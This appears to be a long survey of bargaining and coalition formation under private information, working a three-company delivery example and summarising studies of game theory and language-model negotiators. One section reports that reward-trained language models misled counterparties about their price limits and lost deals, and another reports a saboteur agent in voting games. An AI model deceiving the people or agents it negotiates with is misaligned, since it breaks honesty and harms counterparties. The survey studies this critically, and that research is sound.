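What company 1 believes matters only if it changes company 1's next offer. When company 1 makes the last possible offer, it should offer 0.02 instead of 0.08 only if it is more than 93% sure that the minimum is low. With equal odds, it would offer 0.08 anyway, so company 3 could get more by turning down 0.05 even if its refusal revealed nothing. But suppose company 1 starts out 97% sure that the minimum is low:

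| Chance that company 3 refuses 0.05 if its minimum is low | Company 1's belief in a low minimum after a refusal | Company 1's last offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.02 |

In the first case, a company with a low minimum gets 0.08 instead of 0.05 by refusing. In the second, company 1 expects so much bluffing that it ignores the refusal, which happens once the chance of refusal reaches about 37%. When its partners start out this confident, a company can profit from bluffing only if they think it rarely bluffs, and it may lose a lot by trying.

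A different contract could remove company 3's temptation to pretend that its minimum is high. Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano (2022) study a version of the core in which proposals can reveal the proposer's information or lead others to reveal theirs. For example, company 1 could make a last offer that lets company 3 join for 0.02, with companies 1 and 2 going ahead as a pair if company 3 declines. Company 3 would then gain nothing by pretending. If company 3 is equally likely to accept or decline, company 1 would expect ½ × 0.86 + ½ × 0.76 = 0.81, slightly more than the 0.80 it gets by offering 0.08. Okada's rules do not allow such a contract, because one refusal cancels the whole proposal.

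### Combining offers with language

Negotiators can also learn from what others say. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, combine offers and statements in a single Bayesian update. Each agent considers a list of hypotheses about what another party wants. A hypothesis ranks the issues by importance and describes how the party values the options for each one. With five issues, there are 120 rankings and 720 combinations of option values, for a total of 86,400 hypotheses. After each round, the agent updates all of them:

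P(hypothesis | offer, statement) ∝ P(offer | hypothesis) × P(statement | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The method assumes that parties ask for a lot at first and gradually concede. An offer makes a hypothesis about a party's preferences more likely if, under that hypothesis, the offer would give the party about as much as this pattern predicts. For statements, a language model first turns each one into a simple signal, such as "prefers issue A". The probability of that signal is the weight of issue A divided by the total weight of all issues. If the weights were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, a party would be five times as likely to stress its most important issue as its least important one.

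Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a negotiation over a sports park, in which GPT-4.1 played all six parties. A deal needed the support of at least five, including two with a veto. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 met this condition and only three were acceptable to everyone. The parties had 24 rounds, and the researchers ran each method 500 times:

| Method | Who estimates preferences | All six agree | At least five agree |
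|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and language | All parties | 62% | 89% |
| Offers only | All parties | 56% | 92% |
| Offers and language | The lead party | 46% | 78% |
| Offers only | The lead party | 45% | 82% |
| Language model guesses the values directly | The lead party | 40% | 75% |
| No explicit estimates | Nobody | 37% | 76% |
| Language model guesses the values directly | All parties | 32% | 69% |

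Most of the improvement came from having every party estimate the others' preferences. Adding language raised full agreement by another 6 percentage points, about twice the difference that chance would typically produce in this many runs. It also slightly lowered the rate at which at least five parties agreed. The experiment used only one scenario, so the benefit of language is less certain than the benefit of estimating preferences.

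Even without explicit estimates, one of the parties proposed a workable deal in 97% of runs, so they rarely failed for lack of such a proposal. The estimates must therefore have helped mainly with recognising a workable deal and returning to it in the final round.

It is less clear why the language model's direct guesses worked so badly. With these guesses, the lead party's average squared error was 163, close to the combined method's 159 and lower than the 189 from offers alone. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method's accuracy was more even across the parties, but its errors varied between parties about as much as those of the direct guesses.

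The method also assumes that people mostly tell the truth. Konishi and colleagues propose giving less weight to statements that conflict with a party's offers. This would catch careless liars, but a company that consistently claimed to have high costs and refused low offers would still look honest. The method also does not estimate the lowest total that a party will accept, which is what company 1 needs to know about company 3.

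### Learning from old records

Sometimes agents have records of past coalitions, but experimenting with new ones is impractical. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (Majumdar, 2026) uses such records to find out which coalitions are profitable. Each record shows which coalitions were active and the total payoff, which is the sum of their contributions plus noise. The method assumes that only K of the m possible coalitions contribute anything. It picks the coalition that best explains the payoffs, recalculates the contributions of all the coalitions chosen so far, and then picks the one that best explains the remainder.

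The number of records needed grows in proportion to K log m, where K is the number of profitable coalitions and m is the number of possible ones. Going from 10 companies to 20 raises the number of possible coalitions from about a thousand to about a million, but only doubles the number of records needed if K stays the same. The records must also show the coalitions in varied combinations. If companies 1 and 2 always worked together in the same weeks as companies 3 and 4, nobody could tell which pair made the money. The guarantee for five profitable coalitions requires the overlap between any two coalitions' records to be below one ninth, on a scale where 1 means that they were always active together.

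Majumdar aims to maximise the total gain, so the method would recommend the grand coalition to the three carriers whether or not companies 1 and 2 would stay in it. Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, looks for Nash stable arrangements, in which no agent can do better by moving to other coalitions on its own. Agents can belong to several coalitions, and the value each pair gets from working together depends on the coalition. There are no side payments, so the agents choose their partners but don't bargain over a split.

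How much the records must cover depends on how detailed they are. When they show what each agent gained from every teammate, Cohen requires them to include every coalition size that could result if one agent left a stable arrangement. If even one of these sizes is missing, no matter how many records are available, there are games in which any method can produce an arrangement that some agent could improve on by at least ½, on a scale where a pair's value runs from −1 to 1.

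The proof uses six agents choosing between two coalitions, with records of the first coalition at sizes 2, 4 and 5. Two different games produce identical records, so a learner can't tell which one it is in. In one game, the arrangement is stable when two or all six agents join the first coalition, while in the other it is stable when five join.

Cohen also argues that covering these sizes is enough, but the condition as stated is too weak because it ignores who was in each group. Suppose four agents choose between two rooms, and the records include one, two and three people in each room but never agents 1 and 4 together. These two might work well together in room 1 and badly in room 2, or the other way round, while every other pair is indifferent. The records would be the same in both cases but the right room for agents 1 and 4 would differ, so any method would leave one of them able to gain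 at least ½ in one of the cases. The records therefore also need to show the relevant pairs working together.

Less detailed records require more coverage. If they show only each agent's total gain, Cohen proves that covering the right sizes can still leave some agent able to gain at least 1/20 by moving. It is enough for the records to contain as much information as a large sample of the arrangements that would result from each possible move. The remaining error then shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many.

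Cohen's experiments used up to 25 agents and 30,000 records. The method came close to stability when the records came from random choices, which eventually bring every pair together, but not when only one agent had varied its choices.

Every deal in the three-carrier equilibrium includes companies 1 and 2, so anyone trying to learn from these skilled negotiators could study years of deals without seeing companies 1 and 3 work as a pair. Records from early in training, when the companies still propose almost anything, would be more informative.

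The records also have to be truthful. In Cohen's example, a consulting firm assigns people to teams using past project results and colleagues' evaluations of one another. Consultants can't easily change those results, but once they know how the firm uses the evaluations, they can give a capable colleague a low rating to avoid working with that person again.

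## Deals lost because preferences are private

In the private-minimum variant of the three-carrier example, only company 3 knows whether joining costs it 0.02 or 0.08, which are equally likely. Including it adds 0.12, so a deal is worthwhile either way. Suppose companies 1 and 2 make company 3 one final offer and go ahead as a pair if it refuses:

| Offer to company 3 | If its minimum is 0.02 | If its minimum is 0.08 | Average gain for companies 1 and 2 | Average gain for all three, after costs |
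|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Accepts | Refuses | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Companies 1 and 2 do better by offering 0.02. Company 3 refuses that offer half the time, and companies 1 and 2 then lose a partner that would have added 0.04 after covering its own costs.

The lower offer is a reasonable choice because it is more profitable for them whenever they think the chance of a low minimum is above 40%. An offer of 0.08 would bring in company 3 when its costs are high, but would overpay it by 0.06 when its costs are low.

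The low offer carries little risk because the pair can still go ahead without company 3 if it refuses. Okada's rules would not allow this. No deal would fail if company 3 made the final offer, because it would ask for the full 0.12 and the others could accept without losing anything.

### What no bargaining rule can guarantee

When both sides have private values, changing who makes the offer may not be enough. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a buyer and a seller of a single item. Each knows its own value for the item but not the other's. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can have all four of the following properties:

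1. Each side does best by acting on its true value.
2. Each side, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
3. Whatever the buyer pays goes to the seller, and nobody else puts in money.
4. The two trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and never when the buyer values it less.

Economists call these properties incentive compatibility, individual rationality, budget balance and efficiency.

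The theorem does not apply to the lost-partner example above. Only company 3 has private information there, and including it is always worthwhile, so a mediator could fix its share at 0.08 and everyone would accept. The theorem would apply if companies 1 and 2 acted as a single buyer of company 3's participation, their benefit from including it were also private, and both that benefit and the minimum share company 3 would accept were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.12.

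Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple procedure for such cases in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, also from 1983. Each side submits a sealed offer, and the offers determine whether they trade and at what price. If the price is halfway between the two offers, one equilibrium in the delivery example is:

companies 1 and 2 bid ⅔ × their benefit + 0.01

company 3 asks for ⅔ × its minimum + 0.03

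If the benefit is 0.09 and the minimum is 0.07, the bid is 0.070 and the ask is 0.077, so there is no deal, although a deal would have gained them 0.02. They agree only if the benefit exceeds the minimum by at least 0.03. They lose 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gain, because the lost deals are those with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that for evenly spread values like these, no procedure with the first three properties captures more of the possible gain.

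The companies could save the remaining deals only by giving up one of the other properties. An outside sponsor could let companies 1 and 2 pay only the minimum that company 3 reports, while the sponsor pays company 3 the benefit that companies 1 and 2 report. Neither side's report would affect its own price, so both could safely tell the truth. The sponsor would have to cover the difference, which averages 0.02 per negotiation, as much as the companies gain from the deals. The companies could instead commit to a rule before they learn that week's costs, but some weeks one of them would have to honour a deal it regretted.

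### Rival partners and votes

A proposer is less likely to lose a worthwhile deal when it has several possible partners. Suppose a fourth company could take company 3's place, with its own private minimum of 0.02 or 0.08. Companies 1 and 2 could offer 0.02 to company 3 and, if it refused, to company 4. They would end up without a partner only if both had a minimum of 0.08. The chance of losing a worthwhile deal would fall from 50% to 25%, and with five candidates it would be about 3%.

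An auction could remove even this risk. Each candidate states the lowest share it would accept, and the lowest bidder joins and receives the share its rival asked for. The winner's own bid does not affect what it receives, so no candidate gains by exaggerating. However, companies 1 and 2 would gain only 0.055 on average from the auction, compared with 0.075 from offering 0.02 to each candidate in turn, so they might choose to make offers in turn even though this sometimes loses them a partner.

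Software agents may also fail to bid truthfully when doing so is in their interest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two prompted language models from Meta, without further training, in single-item auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In 30 auctions per model, the bidder with the highest value always won. With Llama 4 Scout, that bidder bid exactly its value of 90 every time, but with Llama 3.1 8B it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Errors of this size would not change the winner in the paper's example, where the next bidder's value is 65, but they could if two bidders had similar values.

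Voting rules matter because each party with a veto can block a deal that falls below its private minimum. Suppose each of five parties has an independent 90% chance of finding a proposal acceptable. The proposal passes 59% of the time if all five must accept, and 92% of the time if four are enough. Each of the extra deals leaves one party worse off than no deal. Okada's rules also let the proposer leave a member with a high minimum out of the coalition instead of outvoting it.

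Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested a four-of-five rule with prompted language models. Five parties with private scores and minimums negotiated over five issues, and one of them secretly wanted no agreement. Every game had a deal that all four honest parties could accept and had enough votes to pass. But the rule allows only one refusal, so if the saboteur always votes no, all four honest parties have to agree.

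In the main experiment, groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in 47% of games, and groups of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%. Honest parties told to bargain hard rejected many proposals that met their minimums: 72% in the Gemini games and 81% in the Grok games. Because preferences were private, the others couldn't tell whether a refusal came from a saboteur or from an honest party holding out for more.

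Sarker and colleagues tried to solve this by having the agents rate one another's trustworthiness after each game. The same five parties played 20 games and carried their ratings from one to the next. By the fifth game, the honest agents ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and rating method. But the ratings alone did not significantly increase agreement. Some honest agents correctly expected the saboteur to vote no, wrongly concluded that the deal was lost, and voted no themselves.

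Explicit advice on using the ratings helped Grok. In a second set of games, with only one hard bargainer among the honest parties, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% without ratings to as much as 68.5% with ratings and advice. When the researchers reused the ratings from earlier games played without advice and added only the advice, agreement in the second set rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from using the ratings better. The advice made little difference to Gemini.

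Without any ratings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed in 94.5% of games, and almost none of its deals gave a party less than its minimum. GPT-5.4 Mini, with its reasoning mode off, agreed in 99.5%, but Sarker and colleagues counted 67.8% as invalid because a party had accepted less than its minimum. A group can therefore agree often because its members don't protect their own interests.

Evidence on unanimous consent with private costs is more limited. Albayaydh and Zhao asked three agents to agree on the same assignment of five tasks within six rounds. The agents succeeded in 1 of 24 trials. The researchers acknowledge design flaws, including that they planned to compare free and structured negotiation but the instructions were the same for both. They suggest requiring only majority consent in a future attempt.

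### What a proposal reveals

A company with private information reveals some of it when it makes a proposal. If company 3 asks for a share of 0.05, its minimum cannot be 0.08, because it would lose money if the others accepted. The others might then refuse and offer 0.02. To avoid this, a company with low costs may ask for as much as a company with high costs would.

Whether an agreement is in the Bayesian core depends on the agents' current beliefs. Okada (2012), in *Non-cooperative bargaining and the incomplete informational core*, also accounts for how a proposal changes those beliefs. Agents exchange goods, and an agreement specifies who gets what for each possible combination of private facts. The agreement is in the signaling core if no coalition objects to it, given what the coalition's informed members would reveal by proposing an alternative.

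Okada connects the signaling core to two bargaining games. In the first, an informed agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and an objection corresponds to an equilibrium of the game. In the second, longer game, every stationary equilibrium outcome lies in the core if the agents' beliefs satisfy a condition called self-selection. Roughly, they must attribute a proposal to the types of agent that would want to make it. In an earlier working paper, *Non-cooperative Bargaining and the Incomplete Information Core*, an informed agent proposes an alternative to the existing agreement, and the coalition has a valid objection if voting down that agreement is an equilibrium.

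These results describe which agreements survive objections when agents interpret proposals correctly, but they don't show that learning agents will come to do so. Even an agreement that survives every objection can yield less gain than full information would allow.

Myerson offered a way to account for this waste in *Cooperative games with incomplete information* (1984). The solution extends Nash's bargaining solution and a version of the Shapley value to agents with private information. It is efficient and fair when measured in "virtual" utilities, which adjust a type's payoff for the cost of keeping other types from imitating it. For companies 1 and 2, including a high-cost company 3 means paying its minimum of 0.08 and also paying more whenever its costs are low:

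virtual minimum = 0.08 + (chance of low costs ÷ chance of high costs) × (0.08 − 0.02)

With equal odds, this virtual cost is 0.14, more than the 0.12 that company 3 adds. Companies 1 and 2 therefore do best by this measure if they leave company 3 out, although including it would be worthwhile at its actual cost of 0.08.

If the companies can check private facts after signing, they can avoid this trade-off. *A non-cooperative bargaining theory with incomplete information* (Okada, 2016) studies two players who negotiate contracts under these conditions. It proves that there is an equilibrium that, in the limit, leads without delay to the Nash bargaining solution for the players' actual types.

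The contract could let companies 1 and 2, again treated as one player, audit company 3's payments to its drivers. Splitting the net gain equally would then give company 3 a share of 0.07 if its minimum was 0.02 and 0.10 if it was 0.08. It would join in both cases, and an exaggerated claim would fail the audit. But training costs are easier to audit than a dislike of a competitor, so this remedy works best when the private preference comes from a measurable expense.

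### What training does to two-party bargaining

Most experiments that train agents to bargain with private information have involved two parties, so they show how deals fail but not whether a third party would have been left out. An early example is *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2020). Its agents were independent learners that used deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action.

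In the first experiment, two agents divided a grid by walking across it and claiming squares. If either stepped on a square that the other had claimed, both received −1. The researchers made some agents risk-averse by having them judge each action by its worst outcomes instead of its average outcome. An agent's share tended to fall as its own risk aversion rose, and to rise with its opponent's. A cautious company may therefore accept a small share because it fears losing the deal, even if it needs the money no more than the others do. Companies that see only its behaviour could mistake this caution for a low minimum.

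The second experiment involved a seller who knew whether a product was good and a buyer who did not:

| Product | Worth to the seller | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High quality | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Trade was always worthwhile, but the agents traded least often when the two qualities were about equally likely. The problem was worse when the buyer valued high quality only slightly more than low quality. If high quality were worth 0.45 to the buyer, a product of unknown quality would be worth 0.375 on average, and the seller would rather keep a good product than sell it at that price. At 0.6, the average is 0.45, and any price from 0.40 to 0.45 could work for both qualities. Unlike company 3's minimum, the hidden fact here changes what the buyer receives. The delivery companies would face a similar problem if only company 3 knew that its drivers were unreliable.

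More recent studies use language models. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had a buyer and a seller, each with a private price limit, bargain for up to ten rounds. In about 65% of the cases they generated, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so both could gain. They first tested five prompted models against one another in 15,000 negotiations. When both sides could gain, they reached a deal 86% to 98% of the time on average, depending on the model and its role.

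Bergemann and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as context for the gains that the models missed. The theorem does not show that these failures were unavoidable, because the models may not have been playing an equilibrium. For comparison, the sealed-offer equilibrium in the delivery example completes only 56% of worthwhile deals, although its ranges of values are different. Agents can close more deals when they do not fully exploit their private information.

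Tough opening offers did not necessarily prevent agreement. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price and then made large concessions. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate.

The researchers then trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations, then were trained with reinforcement learning while bargaining against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled their share of the gains in most conditions but often made them too selective. When selling to GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3% of worthwhile deals before imitation and 49.3% after. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.0%, but the model's share of the gains fell back to 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it had won before any training.

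Bergemann and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reward. Apart from some credit for following the rules and bargaining consistently, an agent earned its share of the gain from a profitable deal and zero for either no deal or a deal at a loss. Walking away from a bad deal was therefore no better than accepting it. In negotiations where no price could benefit both sides, the smaller model sold at a loss 4% of the time before training. Imitation reduced this rate to 0.5% or less, but after reinforcement learning it rose to 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against a model it hadn't trained with. The researchers recommend an explicit penalty for losses. The private-minimum variant already includes one, since company 3 earns less than zero if it joins for a share below its minimum.

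### When profitable bargaining means misleading offers

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied what bargaining agents tell each other about their limits. Their buyers and sellers made simultaneous offers and could send messages. If the bid was at least as high as the ask, they traded at the midpoint. The sellers' possible limits always lay below the buyers', so a price at the boundary between the two ranges would have suited every pair. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore does not apply, and the agents could in principle have avoided every lost deal.

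Five prompted models closed between 97.5% and 100% of deals, but they often misled each other. A language model with access to the true limits rated their honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4. When one side knew both limits, it averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The less informed side tended to trust these misleading claims, yet it won more of the gain. For example, when two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 negotiated and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer won 70% of the gain.

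Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the less informed agents were bolder because they didn't know the other side's limit. In about two thirds of negotiations, these agents opened with an offer the other side could not accept. The better-informed agents made softer offers and conceded more than when both sides knew the limits. Disclosing both limits had little effect on how many deals closed, but it made the average split much more equal. Disclosure might be more useful where private limits cause more negotiations to fail.

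The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding only its share of the gain. They compared trained sellers with untrained ones in negotiations where the seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer did not know the seller's:

| Training method | Change in price, as a share of the gain | Change in honesty score | Change in deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 | −13 percentage points |
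| CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 | −28 percentage points |

GRPO and CISPO are policy-gradient methods that limit updates in different ways. The trained sellers knew how much the buyer could pay, so the additional failures came from asking for too much, not from guessing the buyer's limit wrong. With CISPO, the average price was slightly above that limit, and the untrained buyers lost money on average. Training buyers instead lowered prices by about 0.45 of the gain and honesty by about 0.35 points.

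A third version trained one policy to play both roles against itself. This favoured the seller instead of producing an equal split, and fewer deals closed. When neither side knew the other's limit and the CISPO-trained policy played both roles, the agents lost an additional 8% of the possible gain compared with untrained agents. When it played only the seller, they lost 14%. These figures come from the paper's detailed results. The main text gives a loss of up to 14% for self-play, which seems to be the seller-only result.

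The agents were neither rewarded nor penalised for deceiving each other. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend adding honesty constraints or changing the reward before deploying such negotiators. Blocking messages is not a reliable remedy. When only the buyer knew both sides' limits, blocking messages removed nearly all of the trained buyer's price advantage. But a trained seller in the same condition still pushed prices up, and its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. Even misleading messages had apparently helped the two sides agree.

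### Agreements that waste part of the gain

Agents can also agree and still miss a better deal. When companies divide only money, one can gain only at another's expense, unless they chose the wrong coalition. But a real delivery contract also covers matters such as loading times and depots. If companies 1 and 2 both prefer to load at company 2's depot but each assumes the other prefers company 1's, they may choose company 1's and both end up worse off.

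*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted language models on two-party negotiations with five issues and five options for each. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but each knew only its own preferences. The models reached agreement in 154 of 160 negotiations (96.2%). Only one of those deals (0.7%) was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have made one side better off without hurting the other.

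The Pareto test is very strict here. If the two sides had picked a deal at random from those they would both accept, it would have been Pareto optimal only 1.1% of the time. The amount of value lost is more informative:

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Possible joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best option missed on the shared issue | 76.6% | 75.2% |

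The agents captured almost four fifths of the possible value, but they did no better than chance at recognising what they both wanted. They lost 19.5% of the value when instructed to describe their priorities truthfully and 21.6% when allowed to mislead, a small difference that could be due to chance.

The agents may have relied too much on their own preferences when judging the other side's. Li and colleagues had a model read the same transcripts as an outsider whose own interests either matched the negotiator's or were the reverse. The model identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when the interests matched and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed.

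Giving agents accurate information about each other removes the need to guess. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tried this with pairs of prompted models that shared a limited supply of resources. Each agent had private projects that required different resources. If the two requested more of a resource than was available, both earned nothing. A model that knew all the projects could find the best joint plan by itself, but pairs often failed to agree on one.

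In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the researchers told both agents about each other's projects before they talked. Their combined earnings rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, and they made excessive requests less often. But they found the best plan in only 50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9% without this information. They also became twice as likely to repeat a workable but suboptimal plan in the next round.

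Disclosing preferences also did not make the agents keep their agreements. They abandoned one in 14.8% of rounds without disclosure and 13.8% with it, based on labels from a language-model judge. Unlike agreements in coalitional bargaining, these were not binding, so an enforceable contract could prevent this kind of loss.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether fixed message formats and automatic checks would help agents find better trades. Two prompted agents divided two goods, each worth twice as much to one agent as to the other. Giving each agent all of the good it valued more would produce the maximum total value, and splitting both goods equally would produce 75% of it. The average results for completed deals were:

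| Model | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

All the negotiations with a fixed format ended in agreement, and checking whether offers followed the rules made the results more consistent. These checks can catch an offer made out of turn or an allocation that exceeds the supply. They can't detect that each agent is keeping goods the other values more, because an equal split of everything follows the rules.

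## Breakdown between agents trained separately

Companies can fail to agree even if they know each other's costs and minimums exactly. Company 1's software might have learned to bargain for the Shapley value, while company 3's learned to bargain for equal shares. Either standard would work if every company followed it, but together the two companies may ask for more than there is to divide, even if neither is bluffing.

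Agents that train together can avoid this because each adapts to what the others accept. This is how the companies in Mak and colleagues' study came to propose roughly equal shares. But competing companies would probably train or buy their software separately, and the systems would first interact in a real negotiation.

### Efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria that the parties rank differently. The parties all want to reach one of these equilibria, but they disagree about which. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is easier, because drivers only care that everyone picks the same side.

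Their simplest example is a version of the game "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, give these payoffs:

| Choice | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
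| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow the same coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A welfare function scores each outcome for the group as a whole. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs and is highest for Bach. The egalitarian function takes the worse-off player's payoff and is highest for Stravinsky, while the Nash product is highest for the coin toss. If the payoffs were mirror images, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2), a coin toss would maximise all three functions. Here it doesn't, so two reasonable owners could train their agents on different welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

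Some demands are not reasonable standards. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 would prefer the second, but no impartial welfare function would rank it above the first.

### What happened when the agents met

Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. A LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns next. An amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat) agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes a partner for not cooperating. Some amTFT agents used the total payoff as their welfare function, and others used the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

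They then compared self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they meet agents from other training runs. The draft reports average payoffs per round in the repeated concert game, based on 40 training runs:

| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximise the total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
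| amTFT, both maximise the total, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both penalise inequality, same or different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA agents lost half of their combined payoff when paired with agents trained separately. They had no welfare function, and different training runs had settled on Bach, Stravinsky or alternating between the two. The amTFT agents did well with separately trained partners that shared their welfare function and earned nothing with those that didn't. In the mismatched pairs, each agent kept choosing its own composer, and neither reacted because neither treated the other's choice as a failure to cooperate.

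The same methods kept cooperating with separately trained agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. These games have only one cooperative outcome, so tests that use only such games would not reveal the breakdown.

Agents could be mismatched even if their owners chose the same standard. In the concert game, some agents trained to maximise the total learned the equal outcome instead. The researchers discarded those agents before testing, which a company may not know to do.

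### Standards clash when each favours its owner

The second bargaining game is a modified Coin Game. Two players move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. They can collect one coin only by reaching it together, while one of them can take the other coin alone. Always collecting the first coin together maximises the total payoff but benefits one player more. A fairer standard lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take the second coin without punishment.

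*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* gives cross-play scores for every combination of standards. A score of 1 means that the players did as well as possible by at least one of the standards, and 0 means that cooperation failed:

| One player's standard | Other player maximises the total | Other player penalises inequality | Other player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
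| Penalise inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accept either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents score 0.12 when the advantaged player wants to maximise the total and its partner thinks it fair for the disadvantaged player to take extra coins, but 0.92 when they swap standards. This is probably because the standards conflict only when each favours the player who holds it. Before the swap, the advantaged player punishes its partner for taking the extra coins. After it, the advantaged player would tolerate its partner taking them, but the partner never does. Disagreement about fairness is therefore most dangerous when owners choose the standard that favours them most, as one would expect competing companies to do.

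### Flexible agents can be exploited

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their version of amTFT follows one welfare function from a list of acceptable ones. If its partner seems to be following another standard, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain in this way.

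In the worst case in the table, flexibility on one side raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player is flexible. But a flexible agent always ends up following an inflexible partner's standard. The draft shows the cost with a simple procedure for the concert game. Each player announces which standards it accepts, and the program picks one at random from those they share. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

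| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts only the total | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Only equality | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players are flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the total, and player 2 can raise its own from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, they get nothing, so each does better by insisting only if the chance that the other insists is below one third. If both insisted a third of the time, they would fail in one game out of nine.

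Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow standard A, and also for everyone to follow standard B. An agent that follows A against a partner following B can't earn more than it would by switching to B, because otherwise B would not be an equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues also say that it can't earn more than if both followed A, which is true when each agent prefers its own standard, but not in general. To exceed this limit against many kinds of partner, an agent has to stop playing an equilibrium, and then somebody can gain by exploiting it.

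Later work has addressed parts of the problem. The agents in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) negotiated over items and learned to cooperate with copies of themselves while resisting exploitation by an agent that never cooperates. But the researchers made the items' values public, and such an agent is easier to deal with than a partner that cooperates by a different standard. *ConventionPlay* (2026) identifies conventions from how trained agents perform together, so a designer doesn't need to list them in advance. But it measures success by the pair's joint return, which doesn't show who gets more.

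Language models can be too flexible when they bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), negotiators correctly worked out what the other side wanted and moved their offers towards it, but often got nothing they valued in return.

### Three companies with three standards

The concert game has two players who move simultaneously and know each other's rewards. An amTFT agent uses that knowledge to distinguish a partner with a different standard of fairness from one that isn't cooperating. Company 1 doesn't know the other companies' rewards, so if company 3 refuses an offer of 0.12, company 1 can't tell whether company 3 considers equal shares fair or has high costs.

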